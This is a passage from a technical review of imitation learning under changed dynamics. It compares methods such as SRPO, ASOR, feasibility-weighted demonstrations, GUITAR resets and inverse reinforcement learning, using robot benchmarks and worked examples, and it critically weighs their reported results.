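How much the effort penalty matters depends on the task. Suppose every motor has to work at full instead of half strength. Under the effort terms that Xue and colleagues listed in 2023, the penalty for Ant rises from 1 to 4 per step, in a task where the largest single-step reward is 6. For Hopper, which has three motors, it rises by only about 0.002. Effort is a poor explanation for failures on Hopper, but it could easily change the best way for Ant to move.

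### Several good gaits and the choice of weight

Even when the environment hasn't changed, the expert's states can be a poor reference if a task has several good solutions. Xue and colleagues gave this explanation for SRPO's weaker results on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where several gaits work well. In simple cases, having equally good options does little harm. If an agent can pass a pillar equally well on either side and the expert always went left, a learner that had started to go right loses only some training time by switching. Switching can be harder for a walking robot, because a mixture of two good gaits may make it fall. A learner halfway between them may therefore do worse than if it had kept its own gait.

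It is also risky to judge the harm from imitation by comparing optimal state distributions when two routes have nearly equal returns. If a slight slope makes the return from passing the pillar on the left 0.01 lower than on the right, the optimal policy switches entirely to the right. The old and new optimal distributions then look very different, but copying the old expert reduces the return by only 0.01. The harm is this lost return, which a plot of visited states does not show.

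If the expert's gait suits the learner less well on some robots, a smaller regularisation weight should work better there. The 2023 results fit this expectation, while those for ASOR in 2025 do not. In both studies, a weight of zero corresponds to the base algorithm, MAPLE, on its own:

| Robot | SRPO study: β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | ASOR study: β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
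| Walker2d | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The two halves of the table are not directly comparable, because the studies changed different physical properties and the methods add different rewards. In the SRPO study, the larger weight helped on Hopper and hurt on the other two robots. The clearest case is a HalfCheetah dataset of mixed quality, where the score rose from 0.52 without regularisation to 0.55 at a weight of β = 0.1, but fell to 0.24 at β = 0.3, with standard deviations of 0.01 or less.

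ASOR did better with the larger weight on all three robots, and at β = 0.1 its average was slightly below that of MAPLE alone. Xue and colleagues describe ASOR as robust to fixed settings, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.09 between the two weights. Each score comes from four random seeds, so some of these differences may be noise.

Neither study gives a rule for choosing β before seeing results in the target environment. *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* notes more generally that it is hard to know in advance whether a model from one environment will transfer to another, so transfer can do harm. In the slip example, a few trials would help. Ten runs along the short route have about an 88 per cent chance of at least one slip at p = 0.10, compared with 18 per cent at p = 0.01. But a designer can only run those trials in the target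 environment, and on a real road each slip would be a collision.

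## What the experiments show about benefit and harm

Imitating expert states under changed dynamics can fall short in three ways. It can *harm* the learner, giving it a lower return than the same algorithm would get without imitation. It can *fail to help*, leaving the return about the same. Or it can help, but *less than a filtered version* that drops misleading states. The slip example was a case of harm, because the learner would have found the safe route on its own. An experiment can detect harm only if it also runs the base algorithm without imitation.

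Xue and colleagues made that comparison in the lava grid, on simulated robots, in a driving simulator and in the obstacle-race game. The figures below come from their March 2025 preprint.

### The lava grid and the failure in row 5

The base algorithm in the lava grid was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method. Xue and colleagues report that ASOR, the filtered version, raised PPO's score by a large margin, while SRPO raised it only a little. They attribute SRPO's smaller gain to its reference state distribution, which draws on the optimal states from all layouts even though those states differ between layouts.

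Their breakdown of results by lava position makes this explanation doubtful. PPO and PPO with SRPO both did badly when the moving block of lava was in row 5. PPO has no imitation term, so imitation cannot have caused its failure, which adding SRPO did not fix.

A misleading reference is also a poor explanation for failure with the lava in row 5. In the invented layout with five rows and seven columns, the best route is the same for lava in rows 3, 4 and 5, and differs only for row 2. A simpler explanation is that the agent learned one fixed route. Suppose it ignores the lava flag and always crosses in row 5. When the lava is in row 2, 3 or 4, it reaches the goal in 14 steps, for a return of 0.72. When the lava is in row 5, it walks into it and gets −0.12. Its average return is 0.51, against 0.83 for a policy that uses the flag, but succeeding with three of the four lava positions may be enough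 for training to settle on this route.

This fits Xue and colleagues' remark that both learners mistook two squares in row 5 for optimal ones. They add that ASOR identifies those squares as inaccessible. By the formal definition, however, the middle squares of row 2 in the invented layout are just as inaccessible, since each is lava in one environment out of four. Row 5 is further from the start, and ASOR's estimate of visits fell with that distance. ASOR may have kept the agent out of row 5 simply because agents seldom went there.

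They also ran two state-only imitation methods, GAIfO and SOIL, and concluded that such methods do not suit this task. GAIfO never receives the reward, so that alone could explain a poor score.

### Offline robots

The offline tests have actual numbers to work with. Xue and colleagues combined recordings from the standard simulator, a version with three times the body mass and a version with ten times the density of the surrounding fluid. They used the same three robots and four levels of data quality as in the SRPO study, again with four random seeds per method. They also tested ASOR with parts of its selection rule removed:

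| Robot | MAPLE alone | With SRPO | With ASOR | ASOR, no ranking by visits | ASOR, no ranking by value | ASOR, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

SRPO beat MAPLE alone on eight of the twelve datasets, tied on two and did worse on two. The score fell from 0.45 to 0.43 on Hopper's mixture of medium and expert data, and from 0.41 to 0.32 on Walker2d's medium-quality data. SRPO never scored below MAPLE in the original SRPO experiments, which also varied the density of the fluid, so these drops could be the first sign of harm.

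It is a weak sign. The standard deviations of the two Walker2d scores are 0.19 and 0.17, so with four seeds each, the difference of 0.09 has a standard error of about 0.13. If the true drop were 0.09, each method would need about 60 seeds for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The evidence that ASOR does better than SRPO is stronger. ASOR scored higher on nine datasets, tied on two and was 0.01 lower on one. The gap between their averages is about four times the standard error due to seeds, although more than half of the gap comes from the medium-quality data for Walker2d and Hopper. ASOR has one more setting to tune than SRPO because it selects states by visits as well as value, but it still averaged 0.43 with both shares fixed at 0.3 and 0.42 with both fixed at 0.5.

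It is less clear why ASOR does better. Without its ranking by visits, ASOR selects states by value, as SRPO does. Removing the ranking lowered the average score from 0.45 to 0.39. The whole loss was on Hopper, where the score fell from 0.58 to 0.38, the same as MAPLE alone, while scores on Walker2d and HalfCheetah did not change noticeably. ASOR's advantage over SRPO on Walker2d must therefore come from something else, such as the form of the added reward or the choice of settings.

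Those details evidently matter on Hopper too. SRPO scored 0.47 there and ASOR without visits scored 0.38, though both pick their reference states by value. That 0.09 difference is nearly as large as ASOR's 0.11 lead over SRPO.

Even on Hopper, the benefit of counting visits may have little to do with accessibility. MOPO, the offline method that MAPLE builds on, trains several networks to predict the next state and subtracts their disagreement from the reward. This keeps the agent away from situations that the recordings cover poorly, where the networks' predictions are unreliable. ASOR estimates visits from the same kind of disagreement, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. An agent could benefit from avoiding these situations even if every recording came from one environment. Running ASOR with and without the visit ranking on data from one environment would show how much of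 the gain depends on a dynamics shift.

The random split gives some evidence that a bad reference can do harm. It labels states as worth seeking regardless of value or visits, and on Hopper it scored 0.30, while MAPLE alone scored 0.38. The random split in the 2023 ablation also scored below the base algorithm. But these references are bad because they contain no information about good behaviour, so these results don't show that *expert* states become harmful when the dynamics change.

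On Walker2d, switching to CQL would have helped more than adding expert states to MAPLE. CQL, a standard offline method with no special provision for changing dynamics, scored 0.75 on the medium-quality data and 0.63 on the mixture of medium and expert data, compared with 0.49 and 0.29 for ASOR. But CQL averaged only 0.25 over all twelve datasets, so it is not a general replacement.

### Online robots and traffic

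In the online experiments, where agents learned by acting in a simulator, Xue and colleagues used HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and a car in the driving simulator MetaDrive. They varied wind, joint damping and traffic density, and in some tasks the dynamics changed over time. They built ASOR on ESCP and compared it with ESCP alone, SRPO, a state-only imitation method called GARAT, and several other algorithms. They report that ASOR performed best in every environment, by a large margin in all but HalfCheetah, where the improvement was marginal.

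Their explanation for the exception is that HalfCheetah cannot fall over, so a dynamics shift changes little about which states it can reach. The offline HalfCheetah results fit this explanation, with a gain of only about 0.03 over MAPLE. The offline Walker2d results fit it less well. Walker2d can fall, so by the same reasoning the visit ranking should have improved its results, but it did not.

Another possible explanation is that ASOR's added reward gives the learner an early warning of falls. Xue and colleagues compared the two rewards on Walker2d and found that the added reward dropped sharply in states where the robot was about to fall, while the environment's own reward hardly changed. A learner can use this warning even in an environment that never changes, but it would help little on HalfCheetah, which has no falls.

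In 2023, Xue and colleagues also tested SRPO under a single gravity, where it made little difference. This test helps check whether SRPO's gains come from handling the shift better or from a generally more informative reward. The ASOR experiments all mix several dynamics or layouts, so they provide no such check.

MetaDrive comes closest to the driving example, in which states from light traffic mislead a car in dense traffic. If those states do mislead the learner, one with an unfiltered reference should drive too fast at high densities and crash more often than the base algorithm. Checking this would require speeds and collision rates at each density, because a car that drives too fast in dense traffic may have the same average performance as one that drives too slowly in light traffic.

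### The obstacle race

The obstacle-race experiment is the most useful one for telling harm from weak help, because it measures particular kinds of behaviour. Xue and colleagues trained agents for 6 million steps on ten maps, with PPO as the base, and averaged the following measures over the last million steps:

| Measure | PPO | PPO with SRPO | PPO with ASOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.329 ± 0.308 | 0.337 ± 0.257 | 0.554 ± 0.336 |
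| Goal reward | 1.154 ± 0.085 | 1.513 ± 0.076 | 1.781 ± 0.053 |
| Success rate | 0.361 ± 0.009 | 0.376 ± 0.006 | 0.387 ± 0.005 |
| Trapped rate | 0.012 ± 0.009 | 0.038 ± 0.015 | 0.005 ± 0.005 |
| Unnecessary jumps | 0.064 ± 0.003 | 0.040 ± 0.003 | 0.029 ± 0.003 |

ASOR's increase in total reward is its least certain result, although it looks the most impressive, at about two-thirds over PPO. The spread within each method is larger than the difference between the two. If the figures after ± are standard deviations over four runs, as in the offline tests, the increase of 0.225 has a standard error of about 0.23 and could easily be due to chance. SRPO's total reward was practically the same as PPO's.

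The success rates vary much less, and the improvement is small: ASOR finished about 39 races in 100 and PPO about 36. SRPO achieved more than half of that gain without a filter, so state imitation helped here, and the filtered version helped slightly more.

The results for unnecessary jumps show the same pattern. Xue and colleagues cite them in support of the restriction to accessible states, but SRPO, which has no such restriction, achieved about two-thirds of the reduction. If expert jumps from hilly maps were misleading the learner on flat ones, SRPO should have jumped more than PPO, but it jumped less.

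The trapped rate is the best evidence of harm in these experiments. SRPO roughly tripled it, from 1.2 to 3.8 per cent, and ASOR reduced it to 0.5 per cent. If we treat the spreads as before, SRPO's increase is about three times its standard error. So state imitation without a filter appears to have made one kind of failure more common, although it also raised the success rate.

A misleading reference could explain this. A spot that leads to the goal on one map may be a dead end on another, and the added reward would attract the agent to it on both. The sign of the added reward may also explain the difference. SRPO's published listing adds a reward that is never negative, so an agent can gain by staying where it is. With β = 0.1 and a fifth of the states in the reference, even a classifier that has learned nothing adds 0.025 per step, more than the game's time penalty of 0.02. ASOR's added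 reward is never positive, so an agent has a reason to move on. Exchanging the two reward formulas while keeping each method's reference states would separate these explanations.

Exploration may also help explain ASOR's results. In the first million steps, its policy chose actions more randomly than PPO's, with an entropy of 6.36 against 5.73. Xue and colleagues say that ASOR explores more and gets out of low-reward areas more easily. An agent that tries more things will get stuck less often, whether or not its reference excludes the right states.

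### What the comparisons leave open

The same first author led the work on both SRPO and ASOR, so the people who measured ASOR's advantage over SRPO had proposed both methods. They are less likely than outsiders to have implemented SRPO badly, but it also means that one group chose the tasks, the base algorithms and the settings. Xue and colleagues say in their lay summary that ASOR raises scores "often by large margins", which is fair for Hopper but generous for HalfCheetah and for the success rate in the obstacle race.

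*MOBODY* (2025) proposes a competing offline method and compares it with SRPO, among others. It reports that MOBODY scored best on 29 of 40 tasks and beat SRPO on most of them. It also reports that SRPO, DARA and two other methods fail when the dynamics shift is large. It suggests that this happens because all four learn mainly from source data with an adjusted reward, and so favour transitions that differ little between the environments. DARA doesn't imitate states, so this problem isn't limited to methods with a bad state reference. SRPO's lower score is evidence that a better method exists, but to show harm, SRPO would have to score below its own base algorithm under the same large shifts.

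Most of the experiments also test an easier problem than moving from a source environment to a target. In the offline tests, SRPO and ASOR build their references from data pooled from several environments. Xue and colleagues say they aim to train efficiently in multiple source environments, and that users can then combine this training with a separate method for transfer. When the pool includes the environment where the agent has to perform, some of the reference states are good states from that environment. A reference built from a single, different source has no data from the agent's environment, so results from pooled data probably understate the risk.

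Xue and colleagues did keep the source and target environments separate in their 2023 test on Hopper, but they did not include a learner trained without a reference. The return of 3,748 with expert states in the denser environment could therefore be higher or lower than ordinary training would produce.

Return is an indirect test of the premise that optimal state distributions are similar, because a method can score well for other reasons, which may include caution, early warnings and exploration. The closest thing to direct evidence in the SRPO and ASOR papers is the pair of density plots for the pendulum, which readers must compare by eye.

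### A measurement that would settle the matter

For a direct test, researchers would first train policies to a high standard without imitation, using many seeds in each environment, and record the states they visit. They would then estimate how much those state distributions differ between policies from different environments and between policies from the same environment. The comparison within one environment is necessary because several gaits may work equally well. If two good Walker2d policies differ as much under the same physics as under different physics, the dynamics shift is not what makes the expert's states a poor match.

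Distance alone would not be enough, because two state distributions can be close and still differ in a way that is fatal to the agent. In the invented lava layout, the agent reaches the goal after 8 steps when the lava is in row 4 and after 10 steps when it is in row 2. If the goal counts as a state in which the agent then stays for good, as with the parked car, it takes up 0.92 of the first optimal state distribution and 0.90 of the second at γ = 0.99. The total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, therefore could not exceed 0.10, even if the two routes shared no squares. Yet an agent that follows the old route into the new lava gets −0.06 instead of 0.80. The pillar on a slight slope was the opposite case, with very different distributions and almost no loss.

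The researchers would therefore also need to measure what the reference does to the return. They would train the same learner in the target with several references, using the same form of added reward and the same range of β, and score it on the task's own reward:

| Reference states | What the learner's return would show |
|---|---|
| None | How well the base algorithm does by itself |
| Random states | What the added reward does when it carries no information |
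| All of the source expert's states | Whether imitation helps or harms |
| Only those the learner can reach in the target | Whether inaccessible states were the problem |
| States of an expert trained in the target | How much a correct reference could add |

If the return is lower with the full source reference than with no reference, expert states from that source are harmful. If removing the unreachable states then raises the return to at least that of the base algorithm, inaccessibility caused the harm, and the diagnosis behind ASOR is right. If the return stays low, the harm comes from states that the learner can reach but should avoid. In the slip example, the return would stay low because every state on the short route is accessible at both slip probabilities, so the filter removes nothing. At β = 0.3, the return is 0.58 with the full or the filtered reference and 0.84 without one.

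It is hard to determine which expert states a robot can reach in the target environment. A researcher can train a separate policy to reach a given state, and success proves that the state is reachable, but failure is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a better-trained policy might have succeeded. In a small grid, a computer can list every reachable square and calculate every optimal route exactly. The lava grid, with its known rules and four layouts, would therefore be a sensible place to start.

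## Keeping only the demonstrations a learner can follow

Another way to handle unreachable states is to judge whether each demonstration is *feasible*, meaning that a particular learner can reproduce the demonstration's sequence of states under its own dynamics. Feasibility depends only on the learner's own environment, while a state's global accessibility depends on every environment considered.

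When the trolley blocked a different corridor in each hall, the restriction to accessible states kept the hall and the dock but nothing that connected them. A robot in a hall where the short corridor is open can follow any recording that uses that corridor. A feasibility filter keeps those recordings whole, so the robot always has a complete route to imitate. However, the designer has to rerun the filter for every new learner, which requires that learner's environment or a simulator of it.

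### Scoring a demonstration by trying to follow it

A step from s to s' is feasible if the learner has some action that can produce it. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, look for that action with an inverse dynamics model. For an infeasible step, they train the model to output the closest action rather than "None", because a nearly feasible recording can still be useful. The learner executes these actions in the target environment, and its average distance from the recorded states determines the recording's score. The score is 1 when this distance is below a lower threshold and 0 when it is above an upper one, and falls linearly in between.

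An accurate inverse model can be hard to learn, and its errors add up over a long recording. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, therefore train a policy to follow the demonstrations directly. It learns in a *feasibility decision process*, which has the learner's states, actions and dynamics but its own reward:

1. Each episode starts in the first state of a recording. Starting in the middle would be simpler, but the learner might never be able to get there.
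2. At every step, the reward is minus the distance between the state the policy reaches and the recorded state for that step.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the total, which means staying as close to the recording as the learner's dynamics allow.
4. The distance that remains after training determines the recording's score.

For a recording ξ with states s_t^d, the score is

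w(ξ) = exp[ (−Σ γ_f^t · distance(s_t, s_t^d) − C) / σ ]

Here s_t is the state the trained policy reaches at step t, and γ_f is a discount factor of 0.9. The constant C is usually the total reward on the recording that the policy follows best, which gives that recording a score of 1. A smaller σ makes the other scores fall faster. Three invented recordings of equal length, with σ = 1, show the effect:

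| Discounted following error | Score | Share of the training samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 37% |
| 4.2 | 0.02 | 1% |

Every step in a demonstration gets the same score, because an early deviation increases the distance at all later steps. An ordinary state-only imitation method, GAIfO in most of the tests, then samples expert steps in proportion to their scores. Learning to follow the demonstrations added little training, about 500,000 steps compared with 70 million for the imitation itself.

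In one test, the two-legged Walker2d had to learn to walk with a foot friction of 24.9. It had 50 recordings each from experts with frictions of 19.9 and 9.9, and 500 each from experts with frictions of 0.9 and 0.7. The average returns over five runs were as follows:

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| Feasibility decision process | 3,144 |
| GAIL | 261 |
| Inverse-dynamics score | 227 |
| SAIL | 19 |

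The demonstrations averaged about 3,100, so the filtered learner did as well as its experts. Cao and colleagues attribute SAIL's very low return to its stricter tracking of the recorded states, including infeasible ones. They also found that adding recordings from experts with very different dynamics lowered the returns of all the methods, even though the useful recordings were still in the data.

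Cao and colleagues designed this test to be hard for unfiltered methods. They chose the mixture of recordings so that imitating all of them would not produce an optimal policy, and about 91 per cent came from the two low-friction experts. The advantage over the inverse-dynamics score was also less certain on other robots. On a swimming robot, the returns were 75 and 49, but with five runs each the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.116).

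The score can also be wrong. Because C depends on the best recording available, adding 10 to every error in the table of invented recordings would leave the scores unchanged. A learner with no feasible demonstrations would still imitate the least bad one at full weight. The discount also means that a hazard near the end of a long route would barely lower the score. If the learner follows a very long recording perfectly for 49 steps and then stays one unit away from it, the total error is about 0.05, compared with 9 if it strays by that much from the first step.

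A robot that takes the right path at half the expert's speed falls further behind the recording at every step. A slow robot that learned its way through a maze from a fast one would therefore get a low score for that demonstration, even though it showed the right path.

### Practising from states the learner can reach

A learner can also start its practice from the expert's states. If reaching a goal takes 20 correct choices between left and right, a learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. A simulator can instead start the learner one choice away from the goal, where half its attempts succeed, then two choices away, and so on. Some imitation methods need much less practice because they *reset* the learner to states from the expert's recordings in this way.

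*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines misspecification, where the learner cannot match the expert everywhere. In one example, a humanoid robot can complete a backflip from the halfway point but can't get to that point, so practising the second half wastes computation.

They warn that it can also make behaviour worse in states the learner does reach. For example, a delivery robot that practises from the far side of the trolley learns that the short corridor leads straight to the dock. Its value network may then also give the near side a high value, which would draw the robot into a dead end.

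The GUITAR method resets the learner to states from a policy that the learner could carry out. The imitation reward still comes from a classifier that compares the learner with the expert. Ideally, the resets cover the states of the *optimal realisable policy*. Among the policies available to the learner, this is the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the expert's return, across a given class of reward functions.

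Nobody knows the optimal realisable policy in advance, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest using existing recordings from a similar robot, even mediocre ones. In their theory, how much the recordings can help depends on the largest ratio, over all states, of the policy's share of time in a state to the recordings' share. If the policy spends 10 per cent of its time in a doorway and the recordings spend 2 per cent there, the ratio for the doorway is 5. If the policy visits a state that is missing from the recordings, the ratio is infinite.

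In the main experiment, an Ant had to get through a maze. The expert used the top hallway, but a barrier closed it to the learner, which had to take the bottom one. The two routes shared only the start and the goal. The expert could earn a reward of 1.0 and the learner at most 0.9. GUITAR was the only method that learned to solve the maze by practising in it. The same algorithm failed both when it reset the learner to expert states and when every attempt began at the normal start.

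Two design choices helped GUITAR a lot in this experiment. Its reset states came from an agent that had already learned to solve the learner's own maze. The designers also gave the classifier only the Ant's x-position, which measures progress through the maze, and left out the y-position because it differs between the two routes. With both coordinates, the imitation reward would probably have favoured the closed hallway. All the imitation methods with a classifier had the same restriction, so the comparison between reset states is fair. But the designers had removed the misleading part of the expert's states by hand, which resets alone would not have done.

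In a second version, each attempt ended after 50 steps, so the learner could never reach the second half of the maze. The classifier received the full state this time, and GUITAR learned faster than the version with expert resets.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues then changed the learner's body, for instance by making the segments of Ant's legs 38 per cent larger and shifting the range of its joints. GUITAR learned faster than the version without resets. They couldn't test resets to expert states, because the learner's new body could not match the expert's postures without deforming.

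In these tests, too, the reset states came from a well-trained policy with the learner's own body. Separate tests used recordings from an expert that sometimes acted at random, but the expert and the learner had the same dynamics. On the humanoid robot, those resets had no visible benefit. How well GUITAR works with both mediocre recordings and changed dynamics is still an open question.

### Estimating feasibility during training

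Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, estimate feasibility while the robot is learning to imitate, without a separate stage of preparation. Their method, EF-GAIfO, is a version of GAIfO that gives each demonstrated step a weight:

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm stores the pairs of consecutive states it passes through.
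2. A network learns to compress these pairs and reconstruct them. It usually does this accurately for familiar pairs and badly for unfamiliar ones.
3. The same network reconstructs pairs from the demonstrations. A small error gives a pair a weight of 1, a large error gives it a weight of 0, and the weight falls in a straight line in between.
4. The classifier trains on the weighted demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and its output becomes the reward for the policy.

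The effect on the imitation signal follows from the earlier derivation of the classifier's output. Let ζ be the frequency of a pair in the demonstrations, d its frequency in the robot's experience, and f its weight. The classifier is trained to maximise f·ζ·log D + d·log(1−D), which gives

D/(1−D) = f·ζ/d

GAIfO's reward, −log(1−D), then equals log(1 + f·ζ/d). If a pair is three times as common in the demonstrations as in the robot's experience, the reward is 1.39 at a weight of 1 and 0.35 at a weight of 0.14. At a weight of 0, the demonstration adds no reward.

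The weight also affects steps that the robot can make. The classifier is a neural network, so a high output for an impossible speed tends to raise its output for similar speeds, which pulls the robot towards its limits.

Takebayashi and colleagues first tested this with a point that had to move 8 metres, where exceeding a speed limit ended the attempt. Half the demonstrations stayed within the limit, and the other half followed almost the same path too fast. EF-GAIfO succeeded in 90 per cent of trials and GAIfO in 15 per cent. In another set-up with five different paths, two of them feasible, the success rates were 100 and 50 per cent respectively.

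During training on the single path, the average weight rose from 0.14 to 0.92 for feasible demonstrations and from 0.02 to 0.14 for infeasible ones. The weights rose partly because the robot gained experience and partly because the algorithm gradually increases the percentile of the demonstrations' errors used to set the thresholds. The gap between the two groups is therefore better evidence than the rise that the method can tell them apart.

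Familiarity is also an imperfect test of feasibility, as it was for ASOR's estimates of visits. The robot may be able to make a movement it has never tried, and giving that movement a low weight makes the robot less likely to try it. If all the demonstrations had been too fast, a perfect filter would have left nothing to imitate, even though the robot could have followed the same path more slowly.

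In the harder test, a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, had to walk to an object and pick it up. A person recorded 30 demonstrations with a hand-held device, deliberately including fast reaches and steep tilts. In simulation, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials, depending on the object's position, and GAIfO in 35 to 42 per cent. On the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and GAIfO in 6. A third method, which learns weights meant for imperfect demonstrations in general, also succeeded in 6. The number of trials is small, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials.

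When the demonstrator is still available, correcting an infeasible demonstration may be better than discarding it. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, built a hand-held device that vibrates when a movement exceeds the robot's limits. Afterwards, the demonstrator sees the movement with its feasible and infeasible parts in different colours. They estimate feasibility using learned models of the robot's dynamics. In experiments with 15 people and two tasks, imitation performance was more than 3.2 times as high with feedback as without it.

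### A route the learner can follow but shouldn't

A feasible demonstration may still be suboptimal for the learner. Suppose the trolley blocked the short corridor when the demonstrations were recorded, and somebody has since moved it. The delivery robot can follow every recording through the long corridor exactly, so every feasibility score is 1 and the filter keeps them all. But the short corridor, which none of the recordings show, is now open and worth 0.9, while the long one is worth 0.81.

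Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say it arises especially when the demonstrator is more restricted than the learner. Their method assumes that the learner can find an optimal policy by imitating the useful demonstrations. Their proposed score for random dynamics uses the average following error, so the score would fall if a route became harder to follow reliably. It would not depend on whether leaving the route delays the robot by a few seconds or destroys it.

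The earlier method by Cao and Sadigh does more to address the problem, because it combines feasibility with a score for *optimality*. This score is based on each recording's return, adjusted for the starting state, since a car that starts next to the goal gets a higher return than one that starts far away. The method needs the return of every recording but not the reward function. If the delivery robot had recordings from both corridors, those from the short one would score higher.

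The score works as long as transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the states, because a learner that reproduces a recording then earns the recorded return. If transitions are random, the learner may earn a different return. In the slip example, a successful recording of the short route has a return of 0.92 and one of the safe route has 0.84, however likely a slip is in the target environment. The score would therefore favour the short route even where an expert would avoid it.

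GUITAR does not use the task's reward. Its optimal realisable policy guards against many possible rewards, but its return is still measured against the expert's, not against the best return in the target. Another experiment by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues shows that feasible states can differ greatly in usefulness. In a larger maze, where they treated all the recordings as feasible for the learner, resets to recordings of fewer than 500 steps worked as well as resets to the full set, while resets to the longer recordings failed.

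EF-GAIfO has no information about reward or value either. Takebayashi and colleagues say that it mainly captures the limits of the robot's body, and that feasibility can also depend on terrain, obstacles and object placement. Even an estimator that covered all of these would give full weight to a familiar route that had become a poor choice. The feedback device has the same gap, since it warns people only about movements the robot can't make and not about feasible movements that are poor choices.

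Learners such as SRPO and ASOR do have the task's reward and could use it to close this gap. The policy in the feasibility decision process already tries to follow each demonstration in the target, so the task's reward from those attempts would give the average return from following that demonstration there. At a slip probability of 0.10, the safe route would have the higher average, so a filter that used it would choose correctly, although the slips would have to happen in a simulator.

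## Transferring rewards or transition data instead of states

Feasibility filters still limit the learner to routes that somebody has demonstrated. A learner that knows the expert's goal can look for its own route. When nobody has written down that goal as a reward, *inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. The learner then maximises that reward under the target's dynamics.

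In the slip example, suppose this search finds the correct rewards from an expert at p = 0.01. A learner that optimises them at p = 0.10 takes the safe route, which the expert never took, and earns 0.84 instead of 0.546.

### Learning a reward from a state distribution

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, infer a reward r(s) from nothing but the expert's state distribution ζ. Their method starts with an arbitrary reward network and repeats three steps:

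1. It trains a policy on the current reward, plus a bonus for random actions.
2. It estimates the ratio ζ(s)/d(s) with a classifier, as SRPO does.
3. It adjusts the network's parameters w to bring d closer to ζ.

When the distance is D_KL(ζ‖d), the third step moves w in the direction

cov( Σ ζ(s_t)/d(s_t), Σ ∇r(s_t) )

Each sum runs over the states of one trajectory, and the covariance is over the policy's trajectories. If trajectories through one doorway have higher total ratios than the others, the reward for that doorway goes up.

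SRPO's added reward changes with the learner and becomes the same everywhere once the two distributions match. The network r(s) is a fixed reward, so another learner can train on it from scratch.

Ni and colleagues tested this with a four-legged Ant that ran forward. They learned a reward from recordings of this Ant and used it to train an Ant with two legs disabled and shrunk, which needs a different gait. The new policy scored 141, compared with −30 for a GAIL policy transferred unchanged from the intact Ant. Two other inverse methods scored 130 and 146. Training on the task's true reward gave 316, more than twice the score from the learned reward. The experiment shows only that retraining beats running an old policy unchanged, because it included no learner that imitated the intact Ant's states while practising on the disabled body.

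### When the inferred reward depends on the source

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and some of them work only in the source environment. For the delivery robot, a reward for the command "left" explains the expert perfectly. After the technician swaps the wires, the same reward sends the robot down the long corridor. Ni and colleagues cite a theorem that a reward can produce the right policy under all dynamics only if it depends on states alone. Such a reward cannot include penalties for effort, which matter a good deal for Ant.

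A state-only reward isn't automatically safe either. A second theorem says that the inferred reward equals the true one plus a constant if the true reward is state-only, the inferred reward reproduces the optimal behaviour in the source, and the source dynamics *link* all states. Two states are linked if some state leads to both in one step, and links can form chains. (As with ASOR's penalty, the constant matters only if episodes can end early.)

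Ni and colleagues call the linking condition mild and say that their environments satisfy it. The delivery robot's hall doesn't satisfy it, because although the hall leads to both corridors and so links their entrances, every later state has only one successor. A reward of 1 for entering the short corridor therefore fits the expert's record as well as a reward for reaching the dock. If a trolley then blocks that corridor, a robot rewarded only for entering it has no reason to go to the dock.

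An expert who always takes the best route also reveals little about how bad the alternatives are. At p = 0.01, the short route is best for any slip penalty from 0 to about 3, so the expert's choice doesn't show where in that range the penalty lies. Suppose the designer infers 0.2 when the true penalty is 1. If the learner optimises this reward at p = 0.10, it still chooses the safe route, because a slip also stops it from reaching the goal. At p = 0.03, the error leads it back to the expert's short route, where it does 0.036 worse than it would on the safe route.

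### Fitting the reward in the learner's own environment

The Ant experiment learned its reward under the expert's dynamics. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that has the expert's state distribution but cannot access the expert's environment. The learner has to find a reward whose best policy reproduces that distribution in the target environment, which brings back the problems of state matching.

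In their three-state example, action 1 leads from the start to a good room, worth 1 per step, and action 2 leads to a bad room, worth −1 per step. Neither room has an exit. Suppose action 1 fails in a tenth of the expert's runs and sends it to the bad room, but never fails for the learner. To match the expert's state distribution, the learner has to reproduce these failures by choosing action 2 in a tenth of its runs. At γ = 0.9, its average return is then 7.2, instead of the 9 it would get by always choosing action 1.

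Viano and colleagues compare this learner with one whose expert worked in the target, and bound the difference in return:

difference ≤ γ·R_max·D/(1−γ)²

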